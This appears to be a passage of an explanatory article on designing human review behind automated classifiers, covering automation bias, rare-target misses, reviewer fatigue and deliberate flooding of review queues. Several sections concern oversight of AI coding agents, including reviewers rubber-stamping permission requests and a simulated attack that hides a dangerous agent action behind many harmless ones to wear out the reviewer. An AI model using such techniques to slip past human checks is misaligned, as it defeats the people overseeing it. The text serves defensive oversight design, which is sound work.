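
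### Splitting the person's failures by what the machine did

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out how to calculate the effect of a machine's advice. They studied a breast-screening tool that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram and left the decision to a person. The machine fails if it doesn't mark a cancer, and the person fails by not recalling the woman for more tests. Since the person decides, the failure rate of the whole system is

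P(person misses) = P(person misses | machine right) + t · P(machine wrong)

where

t = P(person misses | machine wrong) − P(person misses | machine right)

The first term in t is the conditional failure rate. If t is 1, the person is right exactly when the machine is. If t is 0, the person does equally well whether the machine is right or wrong.

Their example has invented but realistic numbers for two kinds of cancer.

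| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Machine misses | 7% | 41% |
| Person misses when the machine is right | 14% | 40% |
| Person misses when the machine is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| t | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The human reviewer misses 14.3% of the easy cancers and 60.5% of the difficult ones, for an overall failure rate of 18.9%. Cutting the machine's misses tenfold on the difficult cancers would lower the overall rate to 17.1%. The same cut on the easy cancers would lower it only to 18.7%, even though they are much more common. Per 1,000 cancers, the improvement on difficult cases would remove 37 machine misses and prevent about 18 human ones, while the improvement on easy cases would remove 57 and prevent about two. Even a perfect machine would leave the rate at 16.6%, because people also miss cancers that the machine has marked.

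These predictions assume that people react to the improved machine as they did to the old one. Strigini and colleagues warn that people may instead become less attentive.

They also warn that t can be high even if nobody follows the machine. If an analyst pools the two kinds of cancer in the example, people miss 46% of the cancers that the machine misses and 16% of the others, so t appears to be about 0.31, but it averages only 0.09 within the two groups. Most of the pooled difference arises because people and the machine tend to miss the same difficult cancers. Splitting the cases by difficulty helps, but each group may still mix easier and harder cases. To measure how much people follow a machine, an operator has to have them review the same cases with and without it.

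### Wrong prompts in mammography

In the early 2000s, researchers compared mammogram readers who saw a computer-aided detection tool's marks with readers who did not. The tool was much weaker than current AI. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 professional readers examined the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, with the tool's marks. The researchers deliberately chose a set in which the tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. Another 19 readers then examined the same mammograms without the marks.

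| | Cancers | Recalled with marks | Recalled without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Tool marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Tool marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

On the 20 cancers that the tool missed, these figures give a conditional failure rate of about 43% for readers working alone and 61% for readers who saw its output. The tool's makers meant it only to draw attention to suspicious areas, but readers apparently took an unmarked mammogram as a sign that the woman was healthy. They didn't necessarily notice that the tool had performed poorly. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks had been more useful than in an earlier trial, in which the tool had missed far fewer cancers.

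The tool's errors may not explain the whole difference. Alberdi and colleagues ran the second study because the first had surprised them, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers who saw the tool's marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, though neither difference was significant overall. But the gap was widest, at 25 points, for cancers where the tool had marked nothing. It was still 21 points after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

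Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had each judged 180 mammograms both with and without the tool. The trial had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that the tool's marks raised the share of the 45 easier cancers that the 44 weaker readers recalled by 1.6 percentage points. For the six strongest readers, the marks lowered the share of the 15 hardest cancers they recalled by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The tool had correctly marked only four of those 15 cancers.

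A manager who looked only at the average would have concluded that the tool had no effect. However, the reanalysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff between strong and weak readers after seeing the results, and the larger effect is based on six people. A later experiment suggests the opposite about who is most at risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it, so it is not a reason to exempt senior staff from testing.

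### Showing current AI's verdict from the start

Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work than when paid online participants judged matters they had no stake in.

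*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which expert readers made diagnoses with and without an AI model. Of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 477 were right where the unassisted diagnosis had been wrong, and only 32 were less accurate. The AI was wrong in 120 cases, and readers gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, so the AI's error spoiled at most 12 correct diagnoses. Most of the agreement came from cases that were hard for both the readers and the AI, which is the pattern Strigini and colleagues warn can look like automation bias.

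Other clinicians did worse with wrong advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, on cases the AI got wrong, clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without its advice and 50% accurate with it, so the conditional failure rate rose from 38% to 50%. When the AI could withhold its advice on uncertain cases, accuracy recovered to 55%, but false negatives increased. Withholding uncertain verdicts may therefore be a poor remedy in a review pipeline, where a false negative is a missed bad case.

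The interface should also make disagreeing with the model take about as much effort as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If approving a payment takes one click and blocking it requires a written explanation, a reviewer has a reason to agree with the model whenever it approves.

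### Showing evidence without a verdict

The most useful comparison of displays is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that asked online raters whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The study tested ten displays, each with a separate group of raters. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, which resemble the cases a router would send to people. The paper's overall figures imply the 45% in the last row.

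| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The full display raised overall accuracy slightly, but raters were wrong on about 55% of the sentences the model got wrong, up from 38.5% without help. When raters saw only the quotations, they were wrong on 36% of those sentences, and their accuracy still rose eight points on the sentences the model got right. When they saw the quotations and the model's reasoning but not its verdict, they did not do significantly better than without help, perhaps because the reasoning usually reveals the verdict. A designer who wants to hide the verdict should probably hide most of the reasoning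 too.

People still relied on the full display when the model was wrong, even though every assisted display carried a warning that the information could be misleading. A bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce this reliance.

The advantage of quotations may not last. In a later round, with raters from the same pool who had more practice, quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and seeing the model's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate than working alone. The raters were online workers, and the assistant used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. A better assistant would be wrong less often, but people would not necessarily catch more of its remaining errors.

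*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also measured speed. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

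| | Full article | Matching passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct decision | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (implied) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The acceptance rates imply that people given explanations missed about 59% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people who had the full article. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might still have chosen the explanations for their speed, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The researchers put explanations at a disadvantage by telling the AI to justify each answer even when it was wrong, but a fraud model that explains why it cleared a payment would also justify its wrong decisions.

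On answers that summarised several parts of an article, people who saw only selected passages were somewhat less accurate than those who saw the full text, although the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reviewers should be able to open the whole case when the selected evidence isn't enough.

Showing reviewers several possible answers has had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and did not significantly change it when the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues' raters, who saw three possible answers with reasons, did much worse on the items the model got wrong.

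### Recording a blind verdict first

If people commit to a verdict before they see the model's output, they have to examine the case themselves. This takes at least as long as blind review, plus the time to reconsider. Committing first doesn't seem to lower accuracy much. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians using traditional resources.

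People still sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a tissue measurement was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assisted assessments, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Time pressure did not make these wrong switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. One group switched from its first answer to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and the other did so in 3.9%.

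A pipeline can limit this damage by restricting how reviewers may change their first decision after seeing the model's output. They can block a payment they first approved if the model flags it, but to release one they first blocked, they need new evidence beyond the model's approval or a colleague's agreement. As long as people do the first review as carefully as they would a blind one, the model's output can then only reduce the number of misses, but the rule also leads to more wrong blocks.

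The operator should save each reviewer's verdicts from before and after seeing the model's output. The first verdicts show how often people working alone miss what the model misses, and comparing them with the second shows how much the model's output changes that rate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a reviewer who is thinking carefully may treat the model's agreement as independent confirmation when both opinions rest partly on the same evidence. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

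*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, it rises to 83.1%.

Now suppose the doctor and the AI look at the same blurred scan, and the doctor also flags half of the healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flags. They still both flag 49% of the people with the disease, but now both flag 0.5% of healthy people instead of 0.01%. Two flags then mean only a 9% chance of disease, but a doctor who doesn't account for the correlation will still believe it is 83%.

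When both reviewers judge a case good, their agreement is misleading in the same way, and it matters more for misses. In the running example, bad cases would get past both reviewers nearly three times as often as they would if the reviewers' errors were independent. A human reviewer who finds nothing wrong and sees that the model found nothing either will stop looking too soon.

The paper also works out when showing the AI's estimate does more harm than good. Let λ be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H for the precision of the person's own information and τ_A for that of the AI's, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If λ is below one half, a person who neglects correlation still benefits from any informative AI. Above one half, the person benefits only if

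τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H) · (2λ − 1)

For example, if τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has 70% of the AI's information, the AI improves the person's estimates only if τ_A is above 0.8. A weaker AI would make them worse, even though someone who combined the information correctly would always gain from it.

This theory is about numerical estimates and assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Few operators could measure λ for their own reviewers. But the theory still gives a good reason to show reviewers evidence they don't already have, such as a link to another suspicious account, and to say where it came from. From a score of 0.02 alone, they can't tell whether the model used evidence they don't have.

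### When blind review is worth the cost

The obvious objection to blind review is that it throws away useful help. In the lung pathology trial, hiding the AI's output would have forgone hundreds of correct diagnoses to prevent a few dozen errors. Where a person makes the final decision on every case, this objection is often right. Suppose that showing the output cuts the person's misses by g points when the model is right and raises them by h points when it is wrong, and that the model gets a share m of the bad cases wrong. Showing it reduces misses overall if

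(1 − m) · g > m · h, or m < g / (g + h)

Jain and colleagues' full display raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 16 when the model was wrong. If misses change by the same amounts, the full display reduces human misses overall as long as the model's own miss rate on bad cases stays below a limit of a little under 50%. A model that misses 5% of bad cases is far below that limit, but a model under attack may miss 90%.

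The calculation changes when the person's job is to catch what the model misses. Every bad case among the auto-cleared ones is a model error, so m, the share of bad cases the model gets wrong, is 1, and showing reviewers the model's verdict can only make them catch fewer. The same applies when the person and the model both review every case and either can block it. The model already blocks the bad cases it flags, so helping people recognise those cases too doesn't prevent any more misses.

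In the ordinary human queue, by contrast, the model has flagged every case, including all 475 bad ones correctly. Showing reviewers why it flagged them should help them catch more of the bad cases. The risk is that they will also wrongly block more of the 1,525 good ones. In the study of clinicians' treatment decisions, the false positive rate on cases the AI got wrong rose from 40% to 55% when clinicians saw its output. An operator that shows flags should therefore track wrong blocks as well as misses.

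Speed is the best remaining argument for showing the model's verdict in audits, because faster reviewers can audit more cases. Suppose that showing the verdict lowers the share of audited attacks that people catch from 60% to 40%. At an audit rate of 0.5%, an attacker would get an average of 500 uses out of a trick instead of 333, and at $500 a fraud the extra uses would cost about $83,000. But if the verdict also cut review time by a third, the same staff could audit 0.75% of cases and bring the average back to 333. Operators should therefore choose the audit display with which people catch the most model errors per hour. By that measure, people in Irons and colleagues' experiment caught roughly 17 wrong answers an hour with the full article, 17 with explanations and 26 with passages. (These are estimates, because the published times cover only correct decisions.) If two displays tie, the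 operator should prefer the one without a verdict, because only unassisted reviews measure how often people would catch the model's misses by themselves.

Hiding the model's score achieves little if audited cases arrive in a folder labelled "audit", because reviewers will know that the model cleared them. Audited cases should come through the same queue as flagged ones and look the same on screen. If only flagged cases show a verdict, its absence will reveal which cases are audits. Showing selected evidence without a verdict for both kinds of case avoids this problem, provided the selection doesn't reveal what the model decided.

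## Sizing the human queue against fatigue and flooding

So far, people in the running example have missed a fixed 20% of bad cases. Real reviewers' reliability depends on how many cases the router sends them, how long they can spend on each and how many of the cases are bad. An attacker who can add cases to the human queue can change all three at once.

The example's reviewers already face two very different rates of bad cases. In the ordinary queue, 475 of 2,000 cases (24%) are bad. In a 0.5% audit of auto-cleared cases, the team reviews 490 cases a day and comes across a bad one about every eight days.

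### People miss more when bad cases are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original laboratory experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working breast-screening clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, under invented names. Only one radiologist read each of these mammograms, and the additions raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three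 hours.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were detectable. However, the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, and Evans and colleagues couldn't control which radiologist saw which case in the clinic.

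*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found the effect again under tighter control. Sixty people each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and those who saw a T on 10% of the screens missed it more often than those who saw one on 50%. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering explained most of the gap, though the researchers still think rarity has some direct effect. If mind wandering is the main cause, breaks and more varied work are worth trying.

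Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The standard measure of that ability is

d′ = z(share of bad cases caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly flagged)

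where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. People in the running example catch 80% of bad cases and wrongly block 1% of good ones, so d′ is 0.84 + 2.33 = 3.17. If they become more reluctant to block and catch only 60%, with the same d′, their wrong blocks fall to about 0.18%. A manager who tracks complaints from blocked customers would think the team had improved.

The size of this shift is uncertain because Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies exaggerate it. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The shift can also occur when bad cases are not extremely rare. In the fake-ID experiments in *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever type of case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. The effect may therefore already be present in the ordinary queue, at 24%.

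Warning reviewers to expect more bad cases may not help. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes a study in which errors varied with the true share of targets, not with what the researchers had told participants to expect. Other work suggests that expectations do matter, and the participants may not have believed the instructions.

A more promising remedy is the planted case, a test case with a known answer that the operator inserts into the live queue without the reviewer's knowledge. Many countries already require something similar in airport baggage screening. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets in letter searches and showed people where each one was after they had answered. In one experiment, this raised the share of real rare targets that people found from 68.0%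 to 75.6%, without significantly changing false alarms. In another, people looked for two different letters, and planting only one of them did not make people better at finding the other. A fraud team that plants only stolen-card payments therefore shouldn't expect to catch more fake refund photos.

The evidence on planted cases is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting cases with having two people read each mammogram. Planted cases changed how readily people reported a tumour, but the study found no convincing evidence that they made people better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Greater readiness to report may still be useful where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

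Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every case whether they had been right. In a stream of mostly good cases, such feedback mainly confirms that approving was correct. Operators should probably give prompt feedback on planted bad cases without confirming every routine approval.

The previous section recommended mixing audits into the ordinary queue to hide the model's verdict, and this should help here too. With 490 audits and 2,000 flagged cases in one stream, about 19% of cases are bad, compared with 0.03% in a stream of audits alone. The benefit may shrink if reviewers notice that one kind of case, such as a small payment from an old account, is almost always good.

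### Long sessions and hurried reviews

Fatigue doesn't always make people approve more. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so the later readings produced more false alarms.

People who supervise AI agents seem to err in the other direction. Agents are models that carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, and many ask a person for permission before a risky step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that people make this error.

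Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to the blog Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably contributed to that drop, but even fresh testers let five in six through, so shorter sessions would not have solved the problem. Anthropic used its tests to justify making automatic review the default, so the comparison warrants some caution.

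Overload can also lead people to abandon review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some users turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

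*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code approved it more often and scrutinized it less over time. But approval rates are ambiguous evidence, because they also rise if the code gets better.

### One event can overload both layers

If the data feed that supplies account ages to the model stops working, the model can no longer confidently clear 4,000 ordinary payments a day, and deferrals rise from 2,000 to 6,000 a day. An attacker could cause the same rise by submitting many harmless cases that look suspicious. Either way, reviewers have a third of the usual time for each case. If all the extra cases are good, the share of bad cases in the queue also falls from 24% to 8%. Both changes make people miss more bad cases, so the model's problem makes human review worse too.

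Days like this can account for much of a pipeline's joint failure. Suppose that on 19 days out of 20 the model misses 5% of bad cases and people would miss 20%, while on the remaining day the model misses 40% and people would miss 60%. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each day and that every day has the same number of bad cases. Both would then miss the same 1% of bad cases on ordinary days and the same 24% on the overloaded day, an average of 2.15%. Multiplying their average miss rates gives only 1.5%. The overloaded day accounts for 56% of the joint failures, and an auditor who measures only in quiet weeks won't see them.

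The designer has to decide in advance what happens to the 4,000 cases the team has no time to review properly. The table uses the costs from the section on routing: $500 for a missed fraud, $20 for a wrongly blocked customer and $3 for each extra review. It assumes that people still wrongly block 1% of the good cases they review, and that shorter reviews raise their miss rate from 20% to 50%. It also assumes that the scores no longer separate good cases from bad ones within the queue, so if the excess cases are automatically approved or blocked, the team reviews a random third of the queue.

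| What happens to the 6,000 cases | Bad cases missed, of 475 | Good cases wrongly blocked | Cost of one day's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews, with a delay | 95 | 55 | $61,000, plus the cost of waiting |
| Shorter reviews of every case | 238 | 55 | $120,000 |
| Review 2,000, approve the rest | 348 | 18 | $175,000 |
| Review 2,000, block the rest | 32 | 3,702 | $90,000 |

Delay is the cheapest choice if making an honest customer wait costs less than about $8. It works for a payment the bank can hold, but a harmful post still does damage if it stays online while awaiting review. Delays also continue after the surge ends. After five days, the backlog is 20,000 cases, or ten days' work, and the team can never clear it because normal arrivals already take up all its time.

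Shortening reviews is better than blocking the excess here only if human reviewers' miss rate stays below 37%. Shorter reviews are tempting because they keep the queue moving and nobody outside the team notices a problem.

Automatic approval gives a flooding attacker what he wants, but it is a better choice if the scores still rank bad cases highly. If 90% of the bad cases were among the 2,000 highest-scoring ones, the pipeline would miss 133 bad cases and the cost would fall to about $67,000.

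Blocking an unreviewed case has a lower expected loss than approving it when the chance that it is bad exceeds 20 / (500 + 20), or 3.8%. The 6,000 cases are above that threshold, since 7.9% of them are bad. But an attacker who pushed deferrals above about 12,350 would lower the share of bad cases in the queue below 3.8%, and a pipeline that applied this formula automatically would start approving the unreviewed cases.

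A fixed threshold can't respond to a surge at all. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose admitting a post to human review only if the harm that review would prevent outweighs the delay it adds for other posts. In simplified form, their rule sends a post to people when

weight · expected harm per hour · hours the post will matter > similar posts already waiting

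The expected harm is the harm expected from the better automatic decision, either keeping or removing the post. With a weight of 10, a post with an expected harm of 0.5 per hour over 24 hours goes to review only if fewer than 120 similar posts are waiting. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

The theory assumes that reviewers always see a post's true harm, so it doesn't allow for fatigue. Under its rule, reviewers work on the type of post with the most cases waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review, so an attacker who floods one type could draw reviewers away from the others.

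### A simulated reviewer who tires

If missed cases are the worry, sending more of them to people seems safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when each review makes the next one less reliable. The simulation used 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and the other 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A model scored each action for risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated person. After ℓ reviews, that person was right with probability

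r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
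|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few actions to review lets the model's mistakes through, while sending too many wears out the reviewer. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge, which is partly why so many dangerous ones get through in every row.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one dangerous action behind a run of harmless ones. The reviewer could do 25 reliable reviews. One policy sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions and another sent 26%, so by the formula the reviewer would reach that limit after about 28 harmless actions under the first policy and about 96 under the second. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under the 88% policy and never under the 26% policy. The 26% policy also began to fail at around 100 harmless actions, and by about 250 the attack succeeded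 80% of the time, the most the formula allows.

The reviewers were simulated, and Turan acknowledges that the harm from excessive review follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated person starts out perfect, never recovers and isn't affected by how rare dangerous actions are. The flooding comparison also assumes that the dangerous action reaches the reviewer, but a policy that sends fewer actions to people will probably let more dangerous ones through without review.

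A bank can't set its threshold from these percentages, but it can check the same trade-off with its own figures. Suppose the team in the running example takes on another 1,000 cases a day, including 10 of the 25 bad cases the model now clears. If its miss rate stayed at 20%, the team would catch 388 bad cases instead of 380. If the extra work raised the miss rate by more than about 1.6 percentage points, the team would catch fewer than before.

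### Routers that track a reviewer's reliability

DeCCaF's quotas limit how many cases each analyst gets, but its router treats the analyst as equally reliable from the first case to the last. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the router a running count of the cases it has sent to a person. The paper's simulated reviewers improve as they warm up and then tire. One starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% early in the session and declines towards 70%. The router was more accurate than earlier methods at every split of work between the person and the model, but real people may not follow such a curve.

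Mou and colleagues adapt Mozannar and Sontag's rule by letting the person's accuracy change over time, without assuming a particular curve. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, uses the person's recent record to decide when to defer. In the main tests, the network received feedback on the person's accuracy only for the cases it had deferred. The table shows the combined accuracy of the person and the model.

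| Task and simulated reviewer | Router that ignores time | Router that tracks reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling images, first annotator | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Labelling images, second annotator | 91.51% | 93.66% |
| Labelling images, third annotator | 93.93% | 94.84% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

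The simulated image reviewers followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Replaying those annotators' actual answers produced similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest was not statistically significant. On chest X-rays, a ranking score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for a general group of patients and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency patients. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue in the X-ray test to make the methods easier to compare.

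Recent outcomes mattered less than one would expect from the method's design. Withholding them all from the router lowered performance by at most 0.36 points in the image tests, because the router had already learned in training when each annotator tended to do badly. Outcomes helped more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. An operator might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple limit on cases or hours per shift.

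A fraud team would also struggle to supply the outcomes, since customers' disputes can take weeks to arrive. Planted cases would give a faster signal. Mou and colleagues also note that a router that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer can't detect when the reviewer recovers. They suggest occasionally sending the reviewer a case to check.

For security, the greater danger is that the router will respond to a flood by moving cases from exhausted reviewers to the model, which is what the attacker wants. It should first hold those cases or send them to a fresh reviewer.

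### Setting up the queue

1. Find out how many cases reviewers can handle before their misses rise. Plant cases early and late in the shift, compare the miss rates and set each person's daily limit below the point where they start to climb. Include the types of bad case that the model tends to miss.

2. Reserve capacity for surges. The time needed to clear a backlog is the number of waiting cases divided by the difference between daily capacity and normal daily arrivals. After three days at 6,000 deferrals, a team that can review 2,000 a day has a backlog of 12,000 and no way to reduce it. If trained staff from other departments raise capacity to 4,000, the backlog is 6,000, and they can clear it in another three days.

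3. Limit how many cases each submitter can have in the human queue, counting linked accounts together. With a limit of two, an attacker needs 2,000 apparently unrelated submitters to add 4,000 cases. Hold or refuse anything above the limit. Approving it automatically would reward the flood.

4. Give audits their own queue and their own share of reviewers' time, so that a flood can't crowd them out. The software can still mix audits and flagged cases on the reviewer's screen. Lykouris and Weng protect learning in a similar way, with a small priority queue for posts whose labels would most improve the model.

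5. Choose a default for each type of case before the queue fills up. Hold cases where waiting does little harm. Where holding is impossible, compare the costs of wrongly approving and wrongly blocking. If the default is approval, cap the total value that the pipeline can approve this way, and keep sending a random sample of the excess to people.

6. Set an alarm on the number of deferrals and on the share of reviewed cases that turn out to be bad. In the running example, staff could investigate when deferrals pass 3,000 a day. If the share of bad cases is also falling, the extra cases are probably harmless ones, and someone needs to find out whether a broken feed or an attacker is sending them.

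## Estimating joint failure from audited cases

An operator can't rely on the 60% catch rate assumed in the audit calculations. It has to measure its own by estimating the conditional failure rate, which is the share of the model's misses that people also miss. This is hard because neither layer notices a joint failure.

### Building the two-by-two table

1. Define a miss before looking at any data. For payments, a bad case might be one that the cardholder disputes and an investigator confirms as fraud. A layer misses it by approving it on the evidence available that day. For posts, use the policy in force when the post appeared.
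2. Collect bad cases whose outcomes came from neither layer. Sources include chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a customer's dispute), laboratory results and later investigations.
3. Pick out the cases that the model cleared and have people review them blind. Reviewers should see each case as it looked at the time, at their normal pace and mixed with ordinary work. A special session would probably flatter them, as it did the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study.
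4. Give the same reviewers a sample of bad cases that the model caught, for comparison.
5. Count the results and report an interval as well as the rate.

Suppose the counts come out like this:

| | People missed | People caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model missed | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Model caught | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The conditional failure rate is 30%, twice the rate on cases the model caught. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives the 95% interval:

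(p + z²/2n ± z · √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.30, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%. Smaller samples say much less:

| Model misses reviewed | People also missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If 60 of the 100 misses came from one fraud ring reusing one forged receipt, those 60 are closer to a single observation, and the real uncertainty is much larger.

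The two rows also come from separate samples, so the raw counts don't give a valid estimate of φ. They give 0.18, whereas reweighting the rows gives 0.09 if the model misses 5% of bad cases.

Danish breast screening has unusually good outcome data. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI system on 249,402 past mammograms and matched the results with cancer registries. The study set the AI's threshold so that it found about as many cancers as the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Of 2,033 cancers, the first radiologist missed 742 and the AI missed 741. The AI and the first radiologist disagreed on 23% of the cancers, which implies that both missed about 508. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 270. The first radiologist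 therefore missed about 69% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 36% of all cancers.

Even these outcomes depended partly on the radiologists. Screening found 1,475 of the cancers because radiologists recalled the women, and the first reader caught 85% of those while the AI caught 79%. Of the 558 interval cancers, which surfaced later, the first reader caught 7% and the AI caught 23%. If an auditor had only one of these groups, the choice of group would determine whether the first reader or the AI looked better.

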